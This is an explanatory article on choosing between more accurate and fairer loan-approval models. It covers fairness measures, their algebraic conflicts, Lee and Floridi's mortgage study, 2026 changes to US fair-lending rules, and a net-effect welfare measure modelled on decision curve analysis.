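# Choosing between accurate and fair lending models by their net effect on welfare

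## Two loan models and the choice between them

Lenders increasingly use statistical models to judge loan applications. Such a model uses facts such as income and credit history to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. Developers fit the model to past applications with a recorded outcome, called the label. The label is usually whether the borrower repaid, but some datasets record only whether a lender approved the application.

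Income, savings and credit history differ between social groups, so a model can predict repayment well and still turn down most applicants from a disadvantaged group. Developers can bring the groups' approval rates closer by retraining the model under a constraint or by changing how the lender acts on its predictions. This often reduces accuracy, although researchers dispute whether it has to. The lender then chooses between a more accurate model that approves few people from the disadvantaged group and one that approves the groups at almost the same rate but makes more mistakes, including loans to people who cannot repay them.

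The philosopher Stefan Buijsman (2023) argued in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, drawing on John Rawls's theory of justice, that the lender should add up the effects of all approvals, good and bad, on the disadvantaged group. The lender should accept the less accurate model if it leaves that group better off on balance, and keep the more accurate one if the extra mistakes leave the group worse off.

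### From a predicted chance to a decision

A lending model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, and the lender approves everyone whose estimate is above a chosen threshold. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's (2023) textbook on fairness and machine learning, explains where to set the threshold. If approving someone who will default is as bad as rejecting someone who would repay, the threshold should be one half, which gives the fewest errors. If the wrong approval is worse, the threshold should be higher.

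In lending, approving an applicant who defaults costs more than rejecting one who would have repaid. Suppose the lender earns g on a repaid loan and loses l on a default. An applicant who repays with probability p is worth approving when p × g > (1 − p) × l, or equivalently when p > l / (l + g). Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, used a threshold of 82%, which implies that a default costs the lender 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as rejecting a good customer. They took the 82% from a common American cutoff for prime loans, a credit score of 620. In their 2003 data, that score corresponded to an 82% chance of not falling 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months.

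At that threshold the lender turns away people with a 75% chance of repaying. Most of them would have repaid, so the most profitable threshold is not the most accurate one. Neither threshold accounts for how a loan affects the applicant.

Every decision has one of four outcomes:

| | Applicant would repay | Applicant would default |
|---|---|---|
| Model approves | correct approval (true positive, TP) | mistaken approval (false positive, FP) |
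| Model denies | missed approval (false negative, FN) | correct denial (true negative, TN) |

"Positive" here means approved. Papers differ on this, so readers can easily get the errors backwards. *Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending* (Lee and Floridi, 2020) uses "positive" to mean predicted default, so a false positive is a creditworthy person whom the lender turned away. *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* (Lee, Floridi and Singh, 2021) keeps that convention. Both papers, however, describe some fairness measures in words that fit the opposite convention. For example, they define equal opportunity by the false negative rate, which in their scheme concerns defaulters, but explain it as a rule about people who would have repaid. Where the definitions and verbal descriptions conflict, the descriptions are the safer guide.

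### The measures and their formulas

Let TP, FP, FN and TN stand for numbers of applicants, and N for their sum.

- Accuracy is the share of decisions that turn out right: (TP + TN) / N.
- The approval rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the model approves: (TP + FP) / N, counted within the group.
- Demographic parity requires the approval rate, (TP + FP) / N, to be equal across groups.
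- Equal opportunity requires TP / (TP + FN) to be equal across groups. Among people who would repay, the model must approve the same share of each group.
- Predictive equality requires FP / (FP + TN) to be equal across groups. Among people who would default, the model must again approve the same share of each group.

Accuracy gives equal weight to rejecting an applicant who would have repaid and approving one who defaults. A useless model can also have high accuracy. If 95% of applicants repay, a model that approves everybody is 95% accurate.

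Demographic parity is the easiest of the three parity measures to check, because it needs no record of who repaid. For that reason *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) recommends it where the label is untrustworthy. Hardt and colleagues thought it seriously flawed all the same. A lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages match. They proposed equal opportunity instead. (The name is unfortunate, since Rawls's "fair equality of opportunity" is a much broader idea about access to positions in society.)

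Equal opportunity and predictive equality both depend on whether the people a lender denied would have repaid, which the lender usually cannot observe. This is the problem of selective labels. Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, partly get around it by finding people who sent nearly identical applications to several lenders. If one lender denied an applicant and another approved them, the outcome of the approved loan shows how the denied one would probably have gone.

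### Why the three parity measures collide

Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, 80 would repay, and in group B, the disadvantaged group, 50 would. A reasonably accurate model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity and predictive equality.

The model approves 76 people in group A (72 repayers and 4 defaulters) and 55 in group B (45 repayers and 10 defaulters). The approval rates differ by 21 percentage points, so the model does not satisfy demographic parity.

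The lender could close the gap by approving 21 more people in group B. Only 5 of the people it rejected there would repay, so at least 16 of the 21 will default. Even if the 21 include all 5 repayers, the model then approves 100% of repayers in group B and 90% in group A, and 52% of defaulters in group B and 20% in group A, so both of the other measures fail. The lender could instead cut group A back to 55 approvals. Only 4 of the people approved there would default, so at least 17 people who would have repaid lose their loans, and the share of repayers approved in group A drops from 90% to at most 69%.

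The general reason fits in one line. If r is a group's repayment rate, t the share of its repayers whom the model approves and f the share of its defaulters whom the model approves, then

approval rate = r × t + (1 − r) × f.

When t and f are the same in both groups, the approval rates differ by the gap in repayment rates multiplied by (t − f). In the example, that is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The difference is zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or if t equals f, and a model with t equal to f approves defaulters as readily as repayers. Better prediction does not reduce the difference, since a model that made no errors would approve 80 people in group A and 50 in group B, a larger violation of demographic parity.

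*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) reaches the same result and gives an invented mortgage case in which all three measures do hold. A bank screens 6,000 applications from experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 from young workers, a tenth of whom would. The model selects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in each group, so it treats the groups equally but does no better than selecting 30% of applications at random. It is right in 59% of cases, whereas rejecting everybody would be right in 72.5%.

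Real groups differ in their recorded repayment. Elzayn and colleagues studied 39.3 million American mortgages taken out between 2004 and 2021 and found that 8.3% of Black borrowers and 2.3% of white borrowers fell at least 90 days behind within two years. These figures cover only people who got a loan, not all applicants, and the researchers read them as a sign of wider economic inequality. The fairness measures disagree in this market, much as one would expect from the algebra. Lenders denied Black applicants more often, so demographic parity failed. Among people with several near-identical applications who went on to repay, Black applicants were 6 percentage points less likely than white applicants to have had every application approved, so equal opportunity failed too. Among those who defaulted, about 15% in each group had had every application approved, so predictive equality nearly held.

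A lender that wants to satisfy one of these measures will generally need a different threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved this for decisions to detain defendants before trial. They showed that the best rule applies a single threshold to everyone when there is no fairness requirement, but a separate threshold to each group under demographic parity or predictive equality. The reasoning for demographic parity also applies to loans. A lender that must approve 60% of each group does best by approving the 60% most likely to repay, and the repayment probability at that cutoff differs between groups. American law complicates this because, as Lee and Floridi note, it requires lenders to decide as if they had no information about an applicant's race.

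Hardt and colleagues worked out what the different rules would cost their hypothetical lender, using 301,536 credit scores from people in four racial groups:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit kept |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equal opportunity and predictive equality together | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would have repaid, Black people had a much harder time qualifying than others under the single threshold and an easier time under demographic parity.

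The effect of a fairness rule can look small when measured by accuracy. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) reports a test of another requirement on credit scores of Black and white Americans. Under this requirement, the repayment rate must be the same in both groups among approved applicants, and also among denied applicants. Accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8%. Because the requirement is different, this drop is not directly comparable with the profit losses, but it suggests that a point or two of accuracy is a poor guide to how much a rule changes.

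### The Pareto frontier

Developers who want both accuracy and fairness often train many models and discard any that are worse than another model on both measures. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier, where improving either accuracy or fairness means losing some of the other. The example with two groups of 100 contains three candidates, assuming the best case for the second and third.

| | Model 1: original | Model 2: more approvals in B | Model 3: fewer approvals in A |
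|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 76 | 76 | 55 |
| Approved in group B | 55 | 76 | 55 |
| Gap in approval rates | 21 points | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 86.5% | 81% | 80% |

Model 3 is eliminated because Model 2 has the same gap and is slightly more accurate. Models 1 and 2 remain, since Model 1 is more accurate but Model 2 has equal approval rates. The calculation does not rank one above the other.

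Buijsman points to two decisions that the technique leaves to its users. They have to choose a fairness measure before they can compute anything, and then choose a point on the frontier. The first decision can settle the second. If the developers had measured fairness by equal opportunity, Model 1 would have had both a gap of zero and the highest accuracy, so it would have been the only model left on the frontier.

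For the second decision, Liang, Lu and Mu (2022), in *Algorithm Design*, describe three kinds of designer who might choose different points on the same frontier. A utilitarian wants the lowest total error, a Rawlsian (in their sense) wants the lowest error for whichever group has the higher one, and an egalitarian wants the smallest difference between the groups' errors. Liang and colleagues take no position on who is right. They also show that the available data can sometimes predict one group so much better that even the algorithm best suited to the other group makes fewer errors on the first. The frontier between fairness and accuracy then includes a stretch along which errors rise for both groups while the difference between them shrinks. A designer who cares enough about that difference would consider a model on this stretch optimal, even though another available model makes fewer errors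 on both groups.

In the small example, moving from Model 1 to Model 2 gives group B 5 more loans that borrowers repay and 16 more that they default on. Whether the group is better off depends on how much a default harms a borrower compared with how much a repaid loan helps, and a chart of accuracy against approval gaps shows neither.

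## What approval rates and loan totals measure

Model 2 is a complete success by approval rates alone, because its extra loans in group B count the same whether or not the borrowers repay them. Researchers also compare models by the total value of the resulting loans, which in Lee and Floridi's mortgage study is accuracy expressed in dollars.

### The adverse impact ratio

Analysts often compare two groups using the adverse impact ratio, which is the approval rate of a protected group, such as Black applicants, divided by that of a reference group, such as white applicants. A ratio of 100% is demographic parity. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 80% counts as a sign of adverse impact. The rule comes from employment law, where the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission applies it to hiring and other selection decisions.

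Lee and Floridi applied the rule to mortgages. In their sample of applications from 2011, lenders had approved 29% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, a ratio of 55.8%. They built the sample to contain as many denials as approvals, so this ratio doesn't describe the American mortgage market. In the full data, lenders had approved 75.6% of applications. Weighting the approvals and denials back to their real proportions gives approval rates of about 56% and 77%, a ratio of about 73%, so the lenders still fail the test, but by much less.

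The same correction makes the gap look larger if one compares denials. Black applicants were about 1.5 times as likely as white applicants to be turned down in the sample, and about 1.9 times as likely after reweighting. A lender that approves nearly everyone will almost always pass the four-fifths rule. For example, approving 90% of one group and 99% of another gives a ratio of 91%, even though the first group's denial rate is ten times as high.

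The ratio also doesn't depend on which members of each group get loans. In the example from the previous section, Model 1 approves 76 people in group A and 55 in group B, a ratio of 72%. Six more approvals in group B would lift it just above 80%. Of the 45 people Model 1 rejects in group B, 5 would repay and 40 would default. The lender could approve the 5 who would repay and 1 who would default, or 6 who would default, and pass the test either way.

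Approval rates also leave out people who never apply. Suppose 30 of the 45 people whom Model 1 would reject in group B hear that they have no chance and don't apply. The lender now approves 55 out of 70, or 79%, and its ratio rises above 100% even though it makes no additional loans. Such discouragement is a practical concern. Lee and Floridi cite a Chicago study in which pairs of testers with comparable finances but different racial backgrounds asked lenders about mortgages. Lenders quoted the Black testers lower loan amounts on average and gave them less information and help.

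Two groups could also have the same approval rate while one pays more for its loans. In this kind of test, lenders have also steered minority borrowers more often towards loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which are generally thought to be substantially more expensive.

Lee and Floridi call the 80% threshold "rather arbitrary" and object that it requires similar outcomes no matter how much the groups differ in their ability to repay.

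### What American law requires now

Under American law, disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a policy that looks neutral but harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification. Approval ratios matter mainly for disparate impact, but a low ratio does not prove it, because the lender may be able to justify the policy.

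Two federal statutes cover mortgages, and they diverged in 2026. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 applies to all kinds of credit, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. The Fair Housing Act covers housing, including home loans.

For almost fifty years Regulation B recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". The wording dates to 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. Under the official commentary, a practice with a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender's defence was that the practice met a legitimate business need that less disparate means could not reasonably meet as well. This gave lenders a reason to search for less discriminatory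 models. Under the commentary, neutral factors in a credit scoring system could also be challenged on the same grounds.

The CFPB's final rule of April 22, 2026, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, deleted these passages. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. The rule took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Under the new commentary, neutral criteria break the law only if they stand in for protected characteristics and someone designed or applied them intending to help or hurt people on that basis. The rule also stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility for special credit programmes for underserved groups.

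The requirement of intention matters a good deal for statistical models. Lee and Floridi left race, sex and the minority share of the neighbourhood out of their data, and found that algorithms could still partly infer an applicant's race from the remaining data. With the other features held fixed, applying for a loan insured by the Federal Housing Administration raised the estimated probability that the applicant was Black from about 19% to 36%. A model that learns such a stand-in for race from past data, without anyone intending it, would seem lawful under the new commentary.

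The CFPB based its case on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" listed characteristics and has no phrase about effects comparable to "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act. The agency also argued that the effects test pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change. Consumer groups cited congressional reports from the 1970s that endorsed looking at effects, and argued that the test matters most for automated models, where intent is hard to prove. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows claims based on effects. Stephen Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29 to challenge the amendment.

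The law is more settled for mortgages because the Supreme Court held in 2015, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The holding extends to the part of the Act that governs real-estate lending. In January, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed to delete its regulation on how to prove such a claim and leave the question to the courts. In an August 2026 notice, HUD still described the deletion as a proposal. Deleting the regulation would not undo the Court's decision, and HUD wrote that the change would not affect any rights or obligations.

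A mortgage lender can still face a federal claim over a neutral policy that disproportionately turns away Black applicants, but on the CFPB's reading, a car lender or credit card company with the same policy can face one only if it meant to discriminate. Federal agencies have also become less likely to bring cases. Kate Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August. But some states have strict rules of their own, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

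Lenders therefore still have reason to compare approval rates. Industry groups told the CFPB that, because of the Fair Housing Act and state law, creditors would still have to check how neutral policies affect different groups. Some asked the agency to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' demographics from other data (proxy analysis), but it declined to add guidance on this. One anonymous commenter expected little change in how banks organise their compliance work. These predictions came from interested parties before the rule took effect, so they are weak evidence of how many lenders have kept up the checks since.

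Even the old effects test barely addressed borrowers' welfare. It weighed the disparity between groups against the lender's business need, and its wording did not mention how a default affects the borrower.

### How the loan total works

Lee and Floridi used approval rates for one side of their comparison. For the other, they wanted to measure how much a better algorithm could widen access to credit, which they called financial inclusion.

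The researchers used records that American lenders must disclose under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. They chose 2011 because house prices rose for people who borrowed that year, so a default would more likely reflect the borrower's situation than a general slump. From the applications by Black and non-Hispanic white people, they drew 50,000 approved and 50,000 denied at random. The public records include income, loan amount and neighbourhood, but not credit scores or whether borrowers repaid.

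Lee and Floridi trained five algorithms to predict the lender's decision:

- Logistic regression adds up an applicant's features, each with its own weight, and turns the sum into a probability.
- K-nearest neighbours looks at the five most similar past applications.
- CART (classification and regression tree) sorts applicants through a sequence of simple questions.
- Naive Bayes treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence.
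- Random forest combines the answers of many decision trees.

They measured each algorithm's accuracy by training it on nine tenths of the sample and testing it on the remaining tenth, ten times over.

The conversion from accuracy to dollars assumes a single lender with $1 billion to lend. The lender ranks applicants by their predicted chance of repaying and lends in that order until the money runs out. Borrowers repay either everything or nothing, Black and white borrowers get the same terms, and interest rates are ignored. The expected value of a loan is the algorithm's accuracy multiplied by the loan amount, so a $1 million loan approved by an algorithm with 60% accuracy is worth $600,000. The total expected value of all loans is the measure of financial inclusion.

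Lee and Floridi set this total against the share of Black applicants whom each algorithm denied. They discuss two comparisons in detail, shown here with the dollar difference also converted back into accuracy:

| Switch | Change in loan total | The same change as accuracy | Change in denial rate for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes to random forest | +$55.27 million | +5.5 points | −10.7 points |
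| Logistic regression to CART | +$15.6 million | +1.6 points | +3.8 points |

The study concluded that random forest beats naive Bayes on both measures. The choice between CART and logistic regression was less clear, because CART produces a higher loan total but denies more Black applicants. Across most of the algorithms, higher accuracy went with more denials of Black applicants.

The conversion in the third column needs no further data. Every algorithm lends the same $1 billion, so

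loan total = accuracy × $1 billion.

Each percentage point of accuracy is worth $10 million, so coin-flipping, with an accuracy of 50%, is worth $500 million. Lee and Floridi remark that the algorithms rank in the same order by loan total as by accuracy, but their assumptions guarantee this.

The paper describes CART's advantage of $15.6 million as equivalent to 103 loans of the median size, $150,000. The formula implies only that borrowers will repay more of their loans, not that 103 more people will get a mortgage. At the median size, $1 billion pays for about 6,700 loans whichever algorithm the lender uses.

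Even that does not follow, because accuracy is not the share of borrowers who repay. Accuracy also gives credit for correct denials, which involve no loan at all. The three models from the previous section show how far apart the two can be. Suppose each loan is the same size and the lender spreads $1 billion evenly over everyone a model approves:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
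| Accuracy | 86.5% | 81% | 80% |
| Loan total by the formula | $865 million | $810 million | $800 million |
| Approved applicants who repay | 89% | 80% | 91% |
| Amount borrowers repay | $893 million | $803 million | $909 million |

Model 3 ranks last by the formula but first by the amount of money returned. Its accuracy is low because it rejects many people in group A who would have repaid, but those mistakes cost nothing to a lender with a fixed budget. In Lee and Floridi's version, the lender picks only the applicants it is surest of, so overall accuracy is an even poorer guide to how its loans turn out.

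### Treating past denials as correct

Lee and Floridi had no repayment data, so to calculate the loan total they also assumed that everyone the lenders of 2011 approved repaid in full and everyone they denied would have defaulted. This assumption matters more for fairness than the arithmetic does. Under it, an algorithm's accuracy is how often it agrees with those lenders.

If a lender wrongly turned down a Black applicant in 2011, an algorithm that approves her corrects an injustice. Lee and Floridi count that approval as an error, however, and give the algorithm a lower loan total than one that repeats the denial. They had good reason to expect such cases, since they cite a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study which found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were 8% more likely to be denied than white borrowers after accounting for many risk and loan characteristics.

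The denial rate does not correct for this, since it treats all denials alike. The sample contained 9,350 Black applicants, so a difference of 3.8 percentage points is about 355 people. CART's extra denials shut these people out of loans they could afford if they would all have repaid, but spared them from losing their homes if they would all have defaulted. Lee and Floridi state that their measure ignores whether the people denied would have defaulted, so a reader cannot tell from the two denial rates whether Black applicants do better under CART or logistic regression.

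They offered the study to demonstrate a method and wrote that they were not trying to draw empirical conclusions about discrimination. They added that data on defaults, loan terms and credit history would allow a more meaningful comparison. Their later work, however, presents the two numbers as a way to choose a model, and the weakness lies in that use.

### Key Ethics Indicators

*Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* turned this comparison into a general procedure. Companies track their business with key performance indicators, and Lee, Floridi and Singh proposed Key Ethics Indicators to track ethical aims in the same way.

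The first step is to decide what success would mean for consumers and society, including what harm each kind of error might do. Developers then look for the inequalities and data problems that affect the outcome, and fix what they can, for instance by marketing loans in neighbourhoods the lender has neglected. Next they turn each aim into a number, build several models and compare them. The decision-maker picks the model that best fits its values and records why.

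The worked example on lending again uses the total expected value of loans and the denial rate of Black applicants. It repeats the comparison between CART and logistic regression and leaves the lender to choose between them based on its priorities.

Earlier in their paper, Lee, Floridi and Singh explained why approval rates and loan totals might mislead. They wrote that lenders should try to keep borrowers out of financial difficulty, and that defaults help show whether a lender is granting unaffordable credit. They noted that a default lowers the borrower's credit score and can block later loans. They also warned that trying to improve a fairness measure can harm the group it is supposed to help. On their reading of Rawls, a model that financially harms people who are already disadvantaged fails his standard even if it meets the statistical definition of equal opportunity.

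That is very close to Buijsman's position. Both sides agree that a lender should care about what happens to borrowers after approval, but they disagree about which numbers measure it. Neither the loan total nor the denial rate distinguishes a loan that someone repays from a loan that ruins them. The loan total mixes mistaken approvals with every other kind of error, and the denial rate improves with every additional approval of a Black applicant, good or bad.

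A lender could add an indicator for unaffordable loans to the procedure. The worked example lacks one because the public mortgage records contain no defaults. A lender that followed the example as published could therefore improve its denial rate by approving many people who cannot repay. Their defaults would appear in the loan total only as lost accuracy, and the total would not show which group had suffered them.

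### The case for counting approvals

Approval rates have a practical advantage over a measure of welfare because they are available sooner. A lender knows its approval rates on the day it makes its decisions, but defaults take much longer to appear. A regulator that waited two years for figures like those of Hardt and colleagues would let a harmful policy continue in the meantime.

Approvals are also easier to agree on. Two people who disagree about how badly a default hurts a family can still agree that a lender approved 55 applicants out of 100. They can still dispute some approval figures, since the same mortgage data has produced ratios of both 56% and 73%, but both sides can check the arithmetic. The loan total lacks this advantage because it depends on assumptions about who would have repaid.

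The best argument for measuring approval rates is that they can show when lenders may be shutting people out. Suppose a lender approves 2 of 100 applicants from some group and both repay. Its repayment record with that group is perfect, and no borrower has been harmed. Because of selective labels, nobody knows how many of the other 98 would have repaid. Only the 2% approval rate is a sign that something may be wrong. Lee and Floridi describe how such exclusion can perpetuate itself. Lenders lend to people who resemble past borrowers who repaid, so the groups they have turned away never build the repayment record that would change the lenders' minds.

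In Lee and Floridi's results, naive Bayes was less accurate than random forest and denied far more Black applicants. They suspected that it was relying too heavily on proxies for race. They could suspect this from the denial rate without repayment data, but to find out whether the extra denials had hurt anyone, they would have needed to know how many of those applicants could have repaid.

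## A measure that counts both good and bad approvals

A simple formula captures the combined effect of good and bad approvals that Buijsman wants lenders to compare. If b is a borrower's average gain from a repaid loan and c is a borrower's average loss from a default, then for any group

net effect = b × correct approvals − c × mistaken approvals.

Compared with being denied the loan, a borrower who repays is better off by b, and a borrower who defaults is worse off by c. Neither amount has to be in dollars. A damaged credit score or a lost home can count if someone assigns a number to the harm.

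The choice between two models depends on b and c only through the harm ratio c/b. Doubling both b and c doubles every net effect and leaves the models' ranking unchanged. The ratio for real loans has to be estimated from data, so the examples here use several values.

### The break-even chance

An applicant who repays with probability p gets an average benefit of p × b − (1 − p) × c from a loan. This is above zero when

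p > c / (b + c).

If a default hurts twice as much as a repaid loan helps, a loan is worth having, on average, only for people with more than a 67% chance of repaying. If a default hurts half as much as a repaid loan helps, the break-even chance is 33%.

The lender's rule for making a profit has the same form but uses the lender's gains and losses, so a loan can be worthwhile on average for the lender and not the borrower, or the reverse. Hardt and colleagues' lender approves people with at least an 82% chance of repaying. If the borrowers' harm ratio is 2, this lender turns away people with a chance between 67% and 82%, who would gain from a loan on average. If the ratio is 9, borrowers break even at 90%, and the lender approves people between 82% and 90%, who lose on average.

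### An example with 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people from a disadvantaged group apply for loans of equal size, and 600 of them would repay. The lender has two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 400 | 600 |
| Correct approvals | 380 | 460 |
| Mistaken approvals | 20 | 140 |
| Missed approvals | 220 | 140 |
| Accuracy | 76% | 72% |

Model A is more accurate, but Model B approves 50% more people. If each loan is $10,000, the lender lends $6 million under Model B, of which borrowers repay $4.6 million, and $4 million under Model A, of which borrowers repay $3.8 million.

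The net effects, with b set to 1, depend on the harm ratio:

| Harm ratio c/b | Break-even chance | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 380 | 460 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 370 | 390 |
| 2/3 | 40% | 367 | 367 |
| 1 | 50% | 360 | 320 |
| 2 | 67% | 340 | 180 |
| 5 | 83% | 280 | −240 |

Model B is better for the group when the harm ratio is below 2/3, and Model A is better when it is above. Model B approves 200 more borrowers, of whom 80 repay and 120 default, so the extra borrowers have a 40% chance of repaying. They gain on average only if the break-even chance is below 40%, which is the same as a harm ratio below 2/3.

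Of everyone Model B approves, 77% repay. This is above the break-even chance of 67% for a harm ratio of 2, so the group is better off under Model B than with no loans. But it would be better off still under Model A, because most of the 200 extra loans that Model B makes do harm. The 77% average also includes the good loans that both models make, so it is the wrong average for comparing the two models.

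Choosing a model doesn't require knowing the exact harm ratio. Model A is the better choice whether a default does as much harm as a repaid loan does good, or five times as much. The models from the first section have a different tipping point. Moving from Model 1 to Model 2 added 5 repaid loans and 16 defaults in group B, so the group gains only if a default harms a borrower less than 5/16, or about a third, as much as a repaid loan helps.

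The lender does need to know how the extra borrowers would fare, which is hard to learn because of selective labels. A lender that has been using Model A can see how its 400 loans turned out, but it has to estimate the outcomes of the 200 extra loans that determine which model is better.

### Accuracy as a special case

Accuracy is closely related to the net effect. The number of people who would default is fixed, at 400 in the example, so every mistaken approval means one correct denial fewer. The number of right decisions is therefore

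correct approvals + correct denials = correct approvals − mistaken approvals + 400.

Because the 400 is the same for both models, ranking them by accuracy within a group gives the same order as ranking them by net effect with a harm ratio of 1. Ranking by the amount of money repaid is the same as using a ratio of 0, as if defaults did borrowers no harm. Ranking by approvals is the same as using a ratio of −1, as if a default were as good for the borrower as a repaid loan.

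In the example, choosing the more accurate model is right when the harm ratio is above 2/3 and wrong when it is below. A lender could not tell which case it is in from the models' accuracies (76% and 72%) or their approval rates (40% and 60%).

### Why missed approvals are not subtracted again

The formula has no separate term for missed approvals, but it still counts the loss to people who could have repaid and were turned down. Each missed approval means one fewer correct approval, which lowers the net effect by b.

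Subtracting the benefit lost from missed approvals a second time can change the decision. With a harm ratio of 1, the net effects are 360 for Model A and 320 for Model B. Subtracting another b for each missed approval gives 380 − 20 − 220 = 140 for Model A and 460 − 140 − 140 = 180 for Model B, so Model B ranks higher despite its lower net effect. This affects the ranking in the same way as doubling the benefit of a repaid loan.

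In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, the computer scientist Charles Elkan (2001) traced mistakes of this kind to a baseline that changes partway through the calculation. His example was the cost table for the German credit dataset, which classes 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad risks. The table assigns the bank a cost of 5 for approving a bad customer, 1 for rejecting a good one and 0 for a correct decision. Elkan objected that a denial leaves the bank with the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of denial should have the same cost. The table instead counts the profit missed by rejecting a good customer alongside the money actually lost on a bad one.

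He tested the table on two banks. The first has one customer of each of the four types. It earns 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, for a net loss of 4. The second has four customers who borrow and repay, for a net gain of 4. The banks' results differ by 8, but the table puts their costs at 6 and 0, a difference of 6.

The table does work for comparing two models on the same applicants. In the 1,000-applicant example, Model A's total penalty is 220 + 5 × 20 = 320 and Model B's is 140 + 5 × 140 = 840. The difference of 520 equals the difference between their net effects at a harm ratio of 5. As long as the applicants are the same, an analyst can either credit correct approvals or penalize missed ones, but not both. Elkan's objection matters when comparing two groups of borrowers because the groups contain different people, as do the customers of his two banks.

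A denial can also do harm, for instance by pushing a creditworthy applicant towards a more expensive lender. That harm belongs in b because it widens the gap between getting the loan and not getting it. The harm c is also measured against denial, so it is smaller if the applicant, once denied, would have defaulted on a worse loan elsewhere.

### The same formula in medicine

Doctors have used this measure for years. Many tests select people for some intervention, such as a biopsy, which helps those who have the disease and needlessly burdens those who don't. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed judging such tests and prediction models by their net benefit:

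net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

Here n is the number of patients, TP is the number with the disease who get the intervention, and FP is the number without the disease who get it. The threshold t is the lowest probability of disease at which a patient would choose the intervention. At that probability the expected good equals the expected harm, so t is the break-even chance c/(b + c), and t/(1 − t) is the harm ratio c/b. Multiplying the net benefit by n and b gives the net effect.

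People may find it easier to give a threshold than to judge relative harm. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. The doctor's threshold is 10%, which means that missing such a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a harm ratio of 1/9.

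*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* uses that ratio in a worked example about men with a raised level of PSA, a protein that can indicate prostate cancer. Of every 100 men, 25 have cancer. Doctors can either biopsy everyone or use an additional marker to decide whom to biopsy.

| Per 100 men | Biopsy everyone | Use the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 25 | 22 |
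| Unnecessary biopsies | 75 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 25% | 47% |
| Net benefit | 16.7% | 16.4% |

Biopsying everyone is slightly better, even though it is the right choice for only a quarter of the men. Using the marker avoids 25 unnecessary biopsies but misses 3 cancers, which is about 8.3 biopsies avoided per missed cancer. The doctor would accept up to nine biopsies to find one more cancer, so using the marker isn't quite worthwhile. As with the loans, the comparison depends on the cases where the two options differ.

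A net benefit of 16.4% is as good as biopsying 164 men out of 1,000 and finding cancer in all 164. Similarly, Model A's net effect of 340 is as good for the group as 340 repaid loans and no defaults.

Patients and doctors disagree about the threshold, so Vickers and Elkin plotted net benefit across a range of thresholds, a plot called a decision curve. If one model is best at every threshold a reasonable person would choose, people can agree on the model without agreeing on the threshold. The table of net effects for Models A and B is a small decision curve for loans. The method is now common in medicine. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* reports that a search of the medical database PubMed found more than 3,400 results for 2022.

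### When a missed case is worse

In lending, Buijsman thinks mistaken approvals do the most harm. For an algorithm that diagnoses lung cancer, he expects missed cases to be worse than false alarms, as long as treatment doesn't depend on the algorithm alone. A false alarm could lead to needless chemotherapy, but doctors can guard against that by confirming the diagnosis with other tests. A missed diagnosis may send the patient through many more rounds of tests while an aggressive cancer grows. Buijsman would therefore aim for equal rates of missed cases across groups, though he describes this comparison of harms as speculation and would prefer data on patients' health.

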